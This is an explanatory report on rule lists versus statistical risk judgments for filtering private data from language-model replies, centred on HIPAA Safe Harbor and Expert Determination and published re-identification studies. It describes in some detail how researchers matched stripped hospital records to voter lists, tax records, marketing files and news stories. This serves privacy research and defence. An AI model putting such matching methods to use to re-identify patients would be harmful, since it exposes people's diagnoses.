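# Rule lists versus statistical risk judgments for stopping sensitive data in model outputs

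## Rule lists, risk judgments and the two HIPAA methods

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes reveal private facts about real people. A reply may name someone, give enough details for a reader to identify an unnamed person, or repeat a passage the model memorized from its training data. Hospitals, companies and public agencies that deploy these models can check each reply and block such text before it reaches the reader.

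Checks for sensitive data follow two basic designs, both older than language models. A *rule list* is a fixed set of categories or strings, such as names, phone numbers and account numbers, that must never appear in what an organization releases. A *risk judgment* is an estimate of how likely a release is to expose someone, which the organization compares with a limit it set in advance. Since 2000, U.S. regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) have offered hospitals a version of each, a rule list called Safe Harbor and a risk judgment called Expert Determination.

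The two methods can give different results for the same text. Suppose a hospital puts an AI assistant on its public website, and a visitor asks whether the hospital has experience with stiff person syndrome, a very rare neurological disorder. The assistant replies, "Yes. One of our patients with stiff person syndrome, a retired lighthouse keeper from New England, went years without a diagnosis before he came to us." The reply contains no name, date or number. Most readers could not identify the patient, but a neighbor or former colleague probably could, and a stranger might after an evening searching old local newspapers.

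### Three routes into a reply

The lighthouse keeper's diagnosis could have reached that reply in three ways, and the sentence on the screen would look the same each time.

The assistant may have been given his chart. Many assistants search a store of documents before they answer and copy the relevant passages into the prompt, which is the text the model works from. Anything in the prompt can end up in the reply. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) that harmless-looking replies can also carry traces of private prompt material they never state, and that these traces add up over repeated questions.

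The model may instead have memorized him. *Memorization* means that a model retains particular training text closely enough to reproduce it. This patient might appear in a published case report or in hospital notes used for training. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) explains that this happens readily because developers train models on terabytes of scraped web text and user conversations, often with little or no filtering, and that larger models leak more of what they memorized. Birthdays, email addresses and home addresses leak especially easily.

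Or the model may have inferred the disease, for example from a chart that mentions only a drug, some symptoms and a referral. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study of an AI system called Jev, distinguishes this kind of inference from the extraction of memorized text. It cites earlier work by Staab and colleagues, who showed that language models can infer a writer's age, location and occupation from indirect clues.

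Research on these routes is uneven. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 AI privacy papers from the past decade and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or with cryptographic protection of users' chats. Less than 8% dealt with leaks from the prompt, inference from innocuous details, or the gathering of scattered public facts about a person.

A check on the finished reply sees none of this history. It has the sentence and has to decide about the sentence.

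### Two decision rules

A rule list is easier to write down than a risk judgment. Let L be the set of listed categories and t the text. The organization releases t if nothing in t belongs to a category in L.

For the risk judgment, let A stand for *auxiliary information*, meaning whatever a reader already knows or can look up and combine with the text, and let τ be the limit. The organization releases t if

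P(exposure of anyone | t, A) ≤ τ.

A typical rule list blocks names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers, so it lets a reference to "the lighthouse keeper" through. The result is the same for every reader, because the rule doesn't take into account who is reading.

The risk judgment takes more work, as an example with made-up figures shows. Suppose New England has 15 million people and the disease affects one person in a million, so about 15 patients live there. Suppose also that 150 people in the region, or one in 100,000, once kept a lighthouse. If the two facts are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 15 divided by 100,000, or 0.00015. We know from the reply that one such person exists, so he is almost certainly the only one, but his name is still unknown. A stranger who picks at random from a complete list of former keepers has a one in 150 chance of being right,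 or 0.7%. A neighbor who knows a retired keeper with a strange stiff walk would be right nearly every time. The risk from the same sentence is therefore under 1% or close to 100%, depending on A. A hospital with a limit of, say, 5% would release the sentence to the stranger and withhold it from the neighbor.

The main weakness of a risk judgment is that it depends on A, so someone has to guess what readers know. A list doesn't require that guess, so two people who apply it to the same text should reach the same answer, and an auditor can check the result afterward without any statistics. But a list makes mistakes in both directions. It lets the lighthouse keeper through, and a strict list would also block the hospital's own switchboard number, which exposes nobody.

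"Exposure" covers two harms. *Identity disclosure* happens when a reader links a record or a text to a named person. *Attribute disclosure* happens when a reader learns a new fact about a person, whether or not the reader can tell which record belongs to that person. The website's reply causes both, because the neighbor recognizes the keeper and learns what is wrong with him. Attribute disclosure can also happen without identity disclosure. If a hospital announced that every patient on a certain ward last week had tuberculosis, anyone who knew that a cousin was on the ward would learn the cousin's diagnosis without picking out a record. A check that measures only the risk of identity disclosure would miss this.

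### The detector and the policy

A privacy filter's *policy* defines what counts as sensitive, and its *detector* is the software that finds it. The detector may match patterns, look words up in a dictionary or use a trained model. Discussions of privacy filters often conflate the policy with the detector.

The policy is still a list when the detector is more advanced. Suppose the hospital replaces a simple pattern matcher with a neural network that reads the whole sentence and gives each phrase a score, such as a 97% chance that "Washington" is a surname here and not a city. The score is the probability that a phrase belongs to a listed category. The network never estimates the chance that a reader could identify someone. If the list has no entry for unusual former jobs, even a perfect detector will not flag the mention of the lighthouse keeper. *Recall*, the share of real identifiers that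 a detector finds, would still be 100% in a test that counted only the listed categories. A risk judgment, in turn, can rest on a crude detector, such as a pattern that picks out ages and ZIP codes so that a second program can look up how many people share them.

Medical records raised both problems long before chatbots did. The *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), includes examples from free text, the notes that doctors type without fixed fields. In such a note, "5/97" might be a date or a ratio, so a detector can misclassify it. If an intake note mentions "Newark, NJ" without explanation, the words might refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident, and HHS lets the hospital keep them because nobody can tell which. But the hospital must remove a note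 that the patient is the Executive Vice President of the state university. A detector can easily read those words, but someone first has to decide that a job title can identify a person.

### Safe Harbor

HIPAA's Privacy Rule restricts what hospitals, health insurers and their contractors may do with health information that identifies a patient. Those restrictions no longer apply once an organization de-identifies the information by either of two methods. The HHS Office for Civil Rights issued its guidance on the methods in November 2012. The regulation itself is in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal rules.

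Under Safe Harbor the hospital removes 18 types of identifier. They fall into rough groups:

| Group | What the hospital must remove |
|---|---|
| Names and places | Names; geographic units smaller than a state, apart from some three-digit ZIP codes |
| Time | Every part of a date except the year, and exact ages over 89 |
| Contact and network details | Phone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; web addresses; IP addresses |
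| Personal reference numbers | Social security, medical record and health plan numbers; account numbers; numbers of certificates and licenses |
| Objects | Vehicle identifiers, including license plates; device identifiers and serial numbers |
| The body | Biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints; full-face photographs and similar images |
| Anything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

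The rule covers identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Doctors' names may stay. Parts of identifiers also count, so a file with patients' initials or the last four digits of their social security numbers does not satisfy the rule.

Two of the entries take population size into account. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the combined area of all ZIP codes starting with those digits. Otherwise it must replace them with 000, which applied to 17 prefixes under the 2000 census figures. People over 89 are few enough that the hospital must group their ages as "90 or older" and alter any date that would reveal the age. In HHS's example, a patient born in 1910 and treated in 2010 has their year of birth changed to "on or before 1920."

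The last entry in the table, unlike the others, covers any characteristic that identifies someone, and no one can turn that into a pattern for software to match. HHS's examples include clinical trial record numbers and patient barcodes, but also a job, if the record describes the patient as the current president of the state university.

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information, alone or in combination with other information, to identify the patient. HHS interprets this as clear and direct knowledge and gives four examples. In the first, the hospital knows that a record lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, which together with almost any other detail would identify the patient. In the second, an employee who will receive the data has a relative in it and could recognize the relative from the sequence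 of operations. In the third, the hospital knows that the press reported that a patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once. In the fourth, someone has told the hospital that the recipient has a way to identify people in the data.

But HHS limited the actual-knowledge condition because it intended Safe Harbor to be simple. A hospital does not have actual knowledge just because it has read studies about re-identification, and it need not assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills.

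The Safe Harbor list does not include the lighthouse keeper's disease. It allows "New England", which is larger than a state, but would not allow "northern Maine". His old job is a harder case. A given university has only one current president, but by the figures above 150 people in the region once kept a lighthouse, so the job alone does not identify him. The job and the disease together do, and combinations fall under the actual knowledge condition. If a nurse read the draft reply and realized at once who it was about, the hospital would have that knowledge and could not rely on Safe Harbor. HHS wrote the condition for people who prepare a file and look at what is in it. It offers little protection when software writes and sends the text without anyone reading it, as on the website.

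### Expert Determination

The other method relies on an expert's judgment instead of a list. A person with suitable knowledge of statistical and scientific methods must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. HHS doesn't require a particular degree, but in an investigation it would look at the expert's training and experience.

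HHS declines to put a number on "very small" because the same dataset may be safe with one recipient and unsafe with another. It also declines to set a universal value for *k-anonymity*, the property that each record shares its indirect identifiers with at least k−1 others. An *indirect identifier* is a detail, such as a birth year or a town, that many people share but that can single a person out in combination with other details. In the formula above, HHS leaves τ and much of A to the expert.

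It does provide three principles for thinking about the risk. *Replicability* is how consistently a feature stays the same for a person. A birth date is more replicable than a blood glucose reading, which changes from test to test. *Data source availability* concerns which outside sources contain both the feature and the person's name, and who can access them. Birth and marriage registries are often public, but laboratory reports rarely are. *Distinguishability* is how far the feature sets someone apart. HHS cites estimates that the combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, and that using the full date of birth and five-digit ZIP code instead raises the figure to over 50%.

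The risk is high when all three are high. A laboratory value may be unique in a hospital and still not identify the patient, because nobody outside has a list that pairs such values with names. To name a patient, someone needs a distinctive record, a source with names and a way to match the two. Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of Massachusetts governor William Weld this way in the 1990s. The price of the source can also matter. HHS notes that the voter registry was free in North Carolina and cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert might judge the same data riskier in North Carolina.

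The lighthouse keeper does badly on all three. His former job will never change, and his diagnosis probably won't either. Local newspapers and historical societies write about lighthouse keepers by name. The combination of his job and diagnosis is almost unique. An expert who reviewed the reply would probably shorten it to "one of our patients went years without a diagnosis," which would be nearly as informative for the visitor.

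For datasets, HHS describes three ways to reduce the risk: removing values or whole records (suppression), making values coarser (generalization) and replacing them with slightly different ones (perturbation). It shows how the first two produce k-anonymity in a table of four patients. The expert removes the column for sex, reduces ages to "under 30" and "over 30" and shortens the ZIP codes. This leaves two pairs of patients with matching age ranges and ZIP codes, so k is 2. One of the older pair has a broken arm and the other has acid reflux, so a reader who knows that a neighbor belongs to that pair cannot tell which diagnosis is hers. If both had acid reflux, the table would still be 2-anonymous, but the reader would know her diagnosis. Neither HIPAA method tests directly for this attribute disclosure, because the regulation frames both methods in terms of identifying an individual.

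An expert's conclusion can also go out of date. The regulation sets no expiry date, but HHS reports that some experts issue time-limited certificates because computers improve and new data sources appear. When a certificate expires, data already released does not automatically lose its de-identified status, but the hospital needs another expert review before releasing more.

Both methods mix rules with judgment. Safe Harbor contains a population threshold, an open-ended final category and a condition about what the hospital knows. Experts also use rules of thumb. For example, many state and federal agencies have fixed minimum group sizes for the tables they publish. HHS gives another example, in which a dataset includes one 25-year-old man from a certain area. Five men of that age live there, but the expert has no way to find that out. Instead of estimating the number, the expert applies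 a sensible default rule, which is to assume there is only one and recommend deleting the record.

It is more useful to distinguish the two methods by when someone exercises judgment. For most of Safe Harbor, regulators did so once, in advance, for every hospital in the country. Under Expert Determination, an expert does so again for each dataset and recipient. This costs more, but only the expert could have caught the risk of identifying a lighthouse keeper, which no regulator had thought of.

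HIPAA also lets a hospital share a "limited data set" for research, public health and health care operations if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in it. The data set lacks 16 types of direct identifier but can keep towns, full ZIP codes and exact dates. Congress may extend the use of such agreements. The U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025), as Senator Bill Cassidy introduced it, would have HHS write de-identification standards for companies outside HIPAA, such as makers of health apps. The standards would have to be at least as strict as the current ones, and data would count as de-identified only if the recipient promised in writing not to re-identify it. The bill is not yet law, but the Senate health committee advanced it by 22 votes to 0 on July 30, 2026, according to Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy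 Law to Your Phone*.

### When the release is a model's reply

HHS wrote its guidance for people who hand over files, so a hospital that wants to apply either method to its website assistant faces three differences.

Expert Determination depends on an "anticipated recipient," and the expert can ask what other data that recipient holds and whether they have signed anything. On a public website, the hospital cannot tell whether the recipient is the stranger or the neighbor. A cautious expert would have to assume it is the neighbor, and would then block a lot of harmless text. Auxiliary information has also become easier to collect. Mireshghallah and Li give an example where ChatGPT's deep research feature, asked about a particular person, found the name of that person's cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. An expert who had assumed that no one would find such an obscure source would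 have been wrong in that case.

The recipient can also keep asking questions. HHS already worries about a similar problem with datasets. An expert may approve two versions of the same data, one with detailed locations and coarse ages and the other with coarse locations and precise ages, but only after making sure that nobody can merge them into a version with both. That is manageable with two files, but every answer from an assistant is a new release, and the visitor chooses each question in light of the answers so far. The replies to "Was the lighthouse in Maine?" and "Did he retire before 1990?" might each pass on their own. If every yes-or-no question splits the remaining candidates in half, 24 answers can narrow 15 million people to one, since 2 to the power of 24 is about 16.8 million. Real questions do not divide a population so evenly, and a single answer can rule out far more than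 half. By the figures above, a yes to "Did he keep a lighthouse?" narrows 15 million people to 150. A visitor can also ask open questions, whose answers may reveal much more than a yes or a no. Judging risk one reply at a time will therefore underestimate the danger, and applying a rule list one reply at a time cannot detect it.

Some differences favor the model. A hospital loses control of a dataset once it releases it, but an assistant still answers through the hospital's own server. The hospital can log the questions, cut off a visitor who keeps asking about one patient, or quickly tighten the check. HHS also lets an expert certify the method that generates a dataset, as well as the dataset itself. In principle, then, an expert could certify the whole process that produces the replies, including a limit on questions, although the risk would have to be "very small" even for replies that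 nobody has seen yet.

The last difference, and the hardest to get around, is that an expert can count how many records in a table share each combination of details and find the patients who stand out, but cannot do this for a language model. The training text is far too large for anyone to read, and what the model retained of it is stored in billions of numerical weights that nobody can search for a patient. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any result, removes the need to count because developers can build the limit into training. But it protects only the records used in training under that limit, not a chart that the assistant opens afterward to answer a visitor's question.

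## Re-identification tests of records stripped to the Safe Harbor list

Researchers can measure how well a rule list protects a table of records by trying to put names back on records that lack the listed identifiers, then having someone who holds the real names count the correct matches. For data stripped to the Safe Harbor list, published results range from 0.013% to 25% of the people in a file. Much of the argument over Safe Harbor comes from comparing these two figures directly, even though the tests behind them were designed to answer different questions.

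### Governor Weld's hospital record

On May 18, 1996, Massachusetts governor William Weld collapsed at a graduation ceremony. Newspapers reported his hospital, his tests and his diagnosis of influenza, and said he went home the next day. At the time, the state's Group Insurance Commission was releasing hospital data on state employees to researchers. The data omitted names and addresses but included each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code.

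In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015), Sweeney recalls the arithmetic that made her suspicious of the release as a graduate student. Multiplying 365 birthdays by two sexes and about 78 years of life gives 56,940 combinations, but an average ZIP code has only about 25,000 people, which means many residents must have a unique combination. She bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20. Of the 54,805 voters on it, only Weld had his combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code, and only one hospital record matched it. The case helped persuade HHS to put full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes on the Safe Harbor list.

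The match to Weld was less certain than it sounds. Barth-Jones (2012) points out in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the voter list covered only 55% of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents. An unlisted man with Weld's birthday and ZIP code could have been the patient. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code, and the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)^173, or 62%. With 150 men, it is 66%. By this calculation, the voter list alone left about a one in three chance of a mistake.

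That probably overstates the doubt. The calculation treats all 174 men as possible matches, although the voter list had already ruled out those who were registered. Barth-Jones estimates that 35% of Cambridge's adults were not on the list. If the same share of these men were unlisted, about 61 could have matched. The chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday then rises to about 85%, which is still not proof.

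The date, tests and diagnosis reported in the news were enough to pick out Weld's record, so the voter list was, as Barth-Jones says, neither necessary nor sufficient. He concludes that the case was unusual, since few patients' collapses are shown on television. But the identification depended on what people already knew about Weld, and Safe Harbor deals with only part of that. It would have removed the admission date but left the influenza diagnosis and the tests.

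Safe Harbor works very well against matching to the voter list. A record with only Weld's birth year, sex and the ZIP prefix 021 would have fit about 7,300 men in an area of 1.25 million people.

### Counting who is unique

Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, extended this kind of calculation to every US state. They worked from census counts and did not re-identify anyone. The counts give the number of people of each age, sex and race in a county but not their birthdays, so they had to estimate how many people a birthday would single out.

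Suppose a group has n people and a further detail sorts them into b equally likely values. The expected number of values that exactly i people share is

f(i) = C(n, i) × b^(1−n) × (b−1)^(n−i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. To count unique people, set i to 1, and the formula shrinks to n × ((b−1)/b)^(n−1). The reasoning is simple. A person is unique if each of the other n−1 people has a different value, and each of them does so with probability (b−1)/b.

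One example is a group of 200 Asian men aged 24 in one county. With 365 possible birthdays, the expected number of men who share a birthday with no one else in the group is 200 × (364/365)^199, or about 116.

The other 84 are also at risk, because an attacker who guesses between two men with the same birthday will be right half the time. Benitez and Malin also calculate a "total risk", the number of correct names an attacker could expect after guessing for everyone. When all n people are in the data, it equals b × (1 − ((b−1)/b)^n), which comes to about 154 of the 200 men. Safe Harbor would reduce their birthdays to a year, which would make them all look alike. Then b would be 1, and the attacker could expect one correct guess in 200. Safe Harbor also removes the county, so the real group would be larger.

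The state comparison assumes an attacker who has a complete list of residents with names and every demographic detail in the release. Safe Harbor data includes birth year, sex and race. HIPAA's looser limited data set adds county and full birth date. Benitez and Malin report that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's population is unique under Safe Harbor, and between 10% and 60% under the limited data set. The Safe Harbor range is hard to reconcile with their figure for Ohio, where 0.0003% of people are unique. It looks more like the range for total risk, which is below 0.01% in California and 0.21% in Alaska. The gap between the two policies is large on either measure. In Ohio, 18.7% of people are unique under the limited data set.

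Real attackers don't have a complete list, so Benitez and Malin asked state election offices in 2008 what their voter lists contained and cost. Ohio's list gave only county and year of birth. An attacker using it couldn't match on the exact birth dates in a limited data set, and the share of Ohioans who were unique fell from 18.7% to 0.002%. Texas's list included every relevant field, so it was as good as a complete list, and the total risk stayed at 36.9%. The cost per correct name also varied. North Carolina's list was free and would have given an attacker about 1,431 correct names from Safe Harbor data on the whole state. In West Virginia, an attacker could expect one correct name for $17,000.

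The same deletions therefore protect patients more in some states than in others, and a state election office's decision can change that protection even if the medical data stay the same. Benitez and Malin recommend that organizations estimate the risk locally before sharing data, which amounts to adding a risk judgment to the rule list.

### An attack with a marketing database

The 0.013% figure comes from a test around 2010, when the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, part of HHS, assembled a team of statisticians to try to re-identify Safe Harbor records under realistic conditions. The usual citation is Kwok and Lafky, and Garfinkle (2016) describes the steps.

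The team had about 15,000 admission records of Hispanic patients from one hospital system and 30,000 records with names from InfoUSA, a marketing data company. It looked for anyone with a unique combination of sex, age and three-digit ZIP code. It found 216 such people among the patients and 84 in the marketing file, and 20 of the combinations appeared in both. The hospital system then checked the 20 matches against its own records and found that two were correct.

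The two correct matches were 0.013% of the 15,000 patients in the file, which is the risk to an average patient. They were also 10% of the 20 suspected matches, and *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* uses that figure to compare how often suspected matches turn out to be real. An attacker would use the 10% rate to judge how far to trust a match.

The 18 errors are to be expected because the marketing file is incomplete. A patient can be the only 43-year-old woman from her area in the hospital file and still be one of hundreds in the population. If the marketing file contains just one of those hundreds, the two records will match but probably belong to different women. More generally, Barth-Jones (2020) notes that only records unique in both the sample and the population are at definite risk from exact matching.

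Sweeney objects that the team merely repeated the Weld attack on data designed to withstand it. HHS had coarsened birth dates and ZIP codes because she had used them to match records to the voter list, and the team then tried to match on age and ZIP code. The result is good evidence that the list stops that attack, but it provides little evidence about attacks that use the other columns.

### Attacks that used the other columns

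In 2006, scientists studying household pollution sampled air and dust in 50 homes in Northern California and interviewed one adult in each. Thirty-two homes were in Atchison Village and eight in Liberty Village, both in the industrial city of Richmond, and ten were in rural Bolinas. HIPAA did not cover the data, but the scientists wanted to know whether stripping it to the Safe Harbor standard would make it safe to share.

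In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* (2017), Sweeney and Yoo tried to identify people in a file that contained no town or ZIP code. They had no access to the names, and four coauthors who did scored their guesses.

The attackers first worked out which community each record came from. The scientists had published the range of fluoranthene, a combustion pollutant, in the air outside Richmond homes. The ten records that didn't match the Richmond figures were the ten from Bolinas. The attackers then used home ownership to separate Atchison Village, a cooperative whose residents own shares, from Liberty Village, a rental complex.

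The attackers bought county tax records on all 450 homes in Atchison Village for $35 and compared the room counts and floor areas with those in the study. They used a data broker's website to find the names, birth years and move-in dates of 1,290 adults who had lived at those addresses in 2006. They then used a program to infer each person's sex and ethnicity from their name and search for residents who matched a study record.

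With exact birth years in the file, the program proposed 11 unique matches in Atchison Village. Eight of the names and nine of the addresses were right, which is 25% and 28% of the 32 participants there. For 15 of the 32, the attackers had the correct name in a group of fewer than five. When the scorers put birth years into ranges of 10 or 20 years and left everything else the same, the attackers named only one person correctly. Most of the risk therefore came from exact birth years, which Safe Harbor permits, and an expert who ran this test before release could have removed that risk by coarsening a single column.

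The 25% rate came from one of three communities, and the attack produced no reliable matches in the other two. Liberty Village's rental units were nearly identical and its tenants moved often, and the housing details for Bolinas came from 2013, seven years after the study. Across all 50 homes, the attackers named 16%. They settled on their method after two preliminary rounds with the scorers. They also knew that the participants came from three places with about 3,000 adults in total, far below Safe Harbor's threshold of 20,000 people for ZIP codes.

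However, people outside the study can have that last advantage too. Safe Harbor sets no minimum dataset size, and if a small rural hospital publishes its records under its own name, readers can tell roughly where most of its patients live.

### Starting from a name in the news

Other attackers started with a person and searched for that person's record. Many US states collect data on every hospital stay and sell or give away a version without names. HIPAA doesn't apply to the states when they do this, and most have released more detail than Safe Harbor allows.

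Sweeney paid $50 for Washington State's file of 648,384 hospital stays in 2011. She searched newspapers for stories about people in the hospital, mostly after road accidents, and found 81 people who should have been in the file. The stories usually gave a name, age, home town, hospital and description of the injury. Public records supplied ZIP codes and birth dates. A program found exactly one matching record for 35 of the 81, or 43%. A reporter tried to phone 14 of the 35 and reached eight, all of whom confirmed their records. Ten of the 35 records mentioned matters such as drug dependency or venereal disease that had no obvious connection with the accident.

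Washington's file was far from the Safe Harbor standard because it had five-digit ZIP codes, ages in months and the month of discharge. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues (2018) tried the same attack on data from Maine and Vermont, then again after removing more detail. Their program matched hospital, home area, sex, age and quarter of admission. The team then read the diagnosis codes and other details to see which candidate fitted the news story.

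In the files as released by the states, 69 of 244 people in Maine news stories and 16 of 47 in Vermont stories matched a single record. After the team applied the Safe Harbor deletions by removing admission quarters and areas with fewer than 20,000 people, 8 matches remained in Maine and 5 in Vermont because the files still contained diagnosis codes. One match in the study exposed a college student's history of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, although the newspaper had reported only that a car hit the student.

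These results are less certain than Washington's. Yoo and colleagues did not contact any patients and assumed that their matches were as accurate as Sweeney's. Their two subtotals for Maine, 26 and 35, add up to 61, not 69. Their stripped Maine file also kept the names of seven larger towns, which Safe Harbor would have removed, so the Maine test was somewhat easier than a true Safe Harbor test.

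### Average risk and the risk to a known person

Defenders of Safe Harbor can argue that it has rarely been broken. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks, six of them on health data. Attackers correctly re-identified 26% of records on average, and 34% in the health studies. But in 12 of the 14 cases, nobody had de-identified the data to an existing standard. The only health dataset that met one was the hospital file in the Kwok and Lafky test, where 0.013% of records were re-identified.

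The review's 95% confidence interval for health data ran from 0% to 74%, and it concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge whether de-identification works. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) later disclosed that El Emam had founded a company, Privacy Analytics. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) still cites the single Safe Harbor test as the review's one result for health data de-identified to a standard.

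Barth-Jones starts from Sweeney's own estimate that 0.04% of Americans remain unique under Safe Harbor, allows for people missing from voter lists, and arrives at a risk of about one in 3,500. He likens this to the chance of being affected by a lightning strike. He also doubts that anyone would bother, since he expects a snoop to find it cheaper to hire a private detective, according to Praxagora's *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data*. HHS never promised perfect safety. Deven McGraw, then a senior HHS privacy official, told Health Data Management, in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that critics who demand zero risk misunderstand the purpose of de-identification.

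Critics reply that the attacker is more likely to be an employer, relative or reporter looking for one patient than a stranger trying to name everyone in a file. Such people already know that the patient was in the hospital and roughly why. Sweeney used newspapers because they contain much the same facts. Sweeney and colleagues add that even a wrong match can do harm. Barth-Jones counts an attacker's uncertainty as protection for patients, but an employer who trusts a false match may reject an applicant because of someone else's diagnosis.

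Both sides also suspect that the published record is skewed. El Emam and colleagues think failed attacks are less likely to be published than successful ones, although they acknowledge that embarrassing successes may stay hidden too. Sweeney reports that more than 20 publications rejected her work on Weld and that a court sealed her method for identifying children in a cancer registry.

More tests would help, but they would not end the disagreement, because the two sides are calculating different probabilities. The defenders' figure is the chance that an attacker correctly names a record picked at random from the file. The critics' figure is the chance that an attacker who already knows something about a particular person finds that person's record. The news-story attacks make it possible to calculate both from the same matches:

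| File | People sought | Matched to one record | Share of people sought | Share of all records in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, as sold | 81 | 35 | 43% | 0.005% |
| Maine, as sold | 244 | 69 | 28.3% | 0.065% |
| Vermont, as released | 47 | 16 | 34% | 0.006% |
| Maine, stripped | 244 | 8 | 3.28% | 0.008% |
| Vermont, stripped | 47 | 5 | 10.6% | 0.002% |

Even the attack on Washington's detailed file re-identified a smaller share of all records than the Kwok and Lafky test did. Yet a Washington patient whose accident had been in the newspapers had a 43% chance of being identified. The percentages in the last column are low mainly because the attackers looked for so few people, so they don't show that the other records were safe from someone who knew the patients. The fourth column may overstate the risk, since people in accident reports may be easier to find than patients with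 ordinary complaints.

The defenders' figure can also include the chance that anybody tries. El Emam and colleagues write the overall risk as a product:

P(correct match) = P(attempt) × P(correct match | attempt)

If attacks are rare, the chance of an attempt multiplied by its chance of success is small, however well the attacks work. This is a reasonable way for a health department to estimate expected harm when deciding about a million records. But it understates the risk to a patient whose ex-husband is already looking for her record, because in her case an attempt is certain.

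Anyone who sets a limit on risk must therefore specify which probability it applies to. Maine's stripped file would easily meet a 1% limit if the limit applied to the average record, but would fail if it applied to the person in the news. A hospital faces the same choice when it decides whether its website assistant should protect the lighthouse keeper only from strangers or also from his neighbors.

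## Two datasets released on a statistical judgment: the Heritage Health Prize and edX

An expert who certifies a dataset under HIPAA must document the reasoning but doesn't have to publish it, so outsiders can seldom check a risk judgment the way Sweeney and others checked Safe Harbor. In the early 2010s, two teams made such a check possible by publishing both their data and their methods. One released insurance claims for a prediction contest called the Heritage Health Prize. The other released records of students who took Harvard and MIT courses on edX, an online learning platform. Critics found weaknesses in both releases, mostly in the experts' assumptions about what an attacker would know.

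### How the Heritage team set and tested its limit

In April 2011 the Heritage Provider Network, a health maintenance organization in California, offered $3 million for a program that could predict how many days a patient would spend in the hospital the following year. Contestants anywhere in the world could download three years of claims on 113,000 patients. In *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues (2012) describe how they prepared the data to meet HIPAA's requirements.

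The team first listed three plausible attackers. One was a "nosey neighbor", coworker or ex-spouse who knows a patient's age and sex and something about their treatment. Another would match the file to California's voter list. The third would match it to the State Inpatient Database, a file of California hospital stays without names, to learn more about each patient. The team left out Heritage's employees and subcontractors, who know far more than a neighbor, because contracts already bound them. Contestants had also agreed not to identify anyone, but the team didn't count on being able to enforce that worldwide. It concentrated on the neighbor, reasoning that a file safe from the neighbor would also be safe from the other two.

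The team then assumed that the neighbor knew up to five values from each field in a patient's claims, such as five diagnoses and five lengths of stay. It also assumed that the neighbor did not know which values came from the same claim, had little idea of their order, and could not tell whether the patient was in the file.

Heritage limited the probability of a correct guess to 5%. If F of its members look the same on everything the neighbor knows, a guess among them is right with probability 1/F, so F had to be at least 20. The team cited as precedents the federal Medicare agency, which had kept the probability below 10% in its public claims files, and an analysis of Canadian hospital records, which had used 5%.

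Up to 0.8% of patients could exceed the limit. The team derived this allowance from Safe Harbor, under which about 0.04% of people are unique and, in the worst case, certain to be identified:

0.0004 × 1 = 0.008 × 0.05

(The paper prints 0.004 for the first number, but the equation balances only with 0.0004.) The argument is weak because it assigns a 5% risk to the patients whose risk is above 5%. If all of them were unique, the file would have 20 times the Safe Harbor share of unique people. El Emam and colleagues consider that worst case elsewhere in the paper and calculate that an attacker could then identify at most 5.8% of patients.

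The team then removed patients who had HIV, an abortion, or a rare and visible disease, because Heritage would accept no risk for them. This step amounts to a rule list, and it would probably have removed a lighthouse keeper with stiff person syndrome. For everyone else, a program searched for the combination of coarser fields that lost the least information while staying within the limit. Ages became ten-year bands, with everyone aged 80 or older in one group. The time since a patient's first claim became four-week intervals, and diagnosis codes became 45 broad groups.

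Finally, a programmer who had not worked on the de-identification wrote a simulated neighbor. In each of 10,000 attempts, it picked a Heritage member at random, drew some facts from that person's fuller record and guessed among the matching records in the released file. It was right 0.84% of the time. The team reran the simulation with better-informed neighbors:

| What the neighbor knows | Up to 5 values per field | Up to 10 | Up to 15 |
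|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.84% | 0.94% | 1.17% |
| Also which values belong together in one claim | 3.67% | 3.72% | 3.87% |
| Also the order of one pair of values per field | 0.96% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Every result is below the 5% limit, although knowing one complete claim more than quadruples the risk. However, the results are averages over all members, while the limit was meant for individual patients. The simulation also counted every search for someone outside the file as a failure, so it understates the risk from a neighbor who knows that the patient is in the file. In an example El Emam and colleagues use, the file holds a 20% sample of members, so about four of 20 members who look alike would be in it. The neighbor would then have a 25% chance of guessing right, five times the limit.

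### Narayanan's better-informed attacker

Narayanan (2011), in *An Adversarial Analysis of the Reidentifiability of the Heritage Health Prize Dataset*, assumed that the attacker had different knowledge. He was a computer scientist on the contest's advisory board, and had won an earlier contest on the same website by re-identifying its data. He saw no reason to rule out an attacker who knew whether a patient's heart attack came before their broken arm, since people who review hospitals online often give such timelines.

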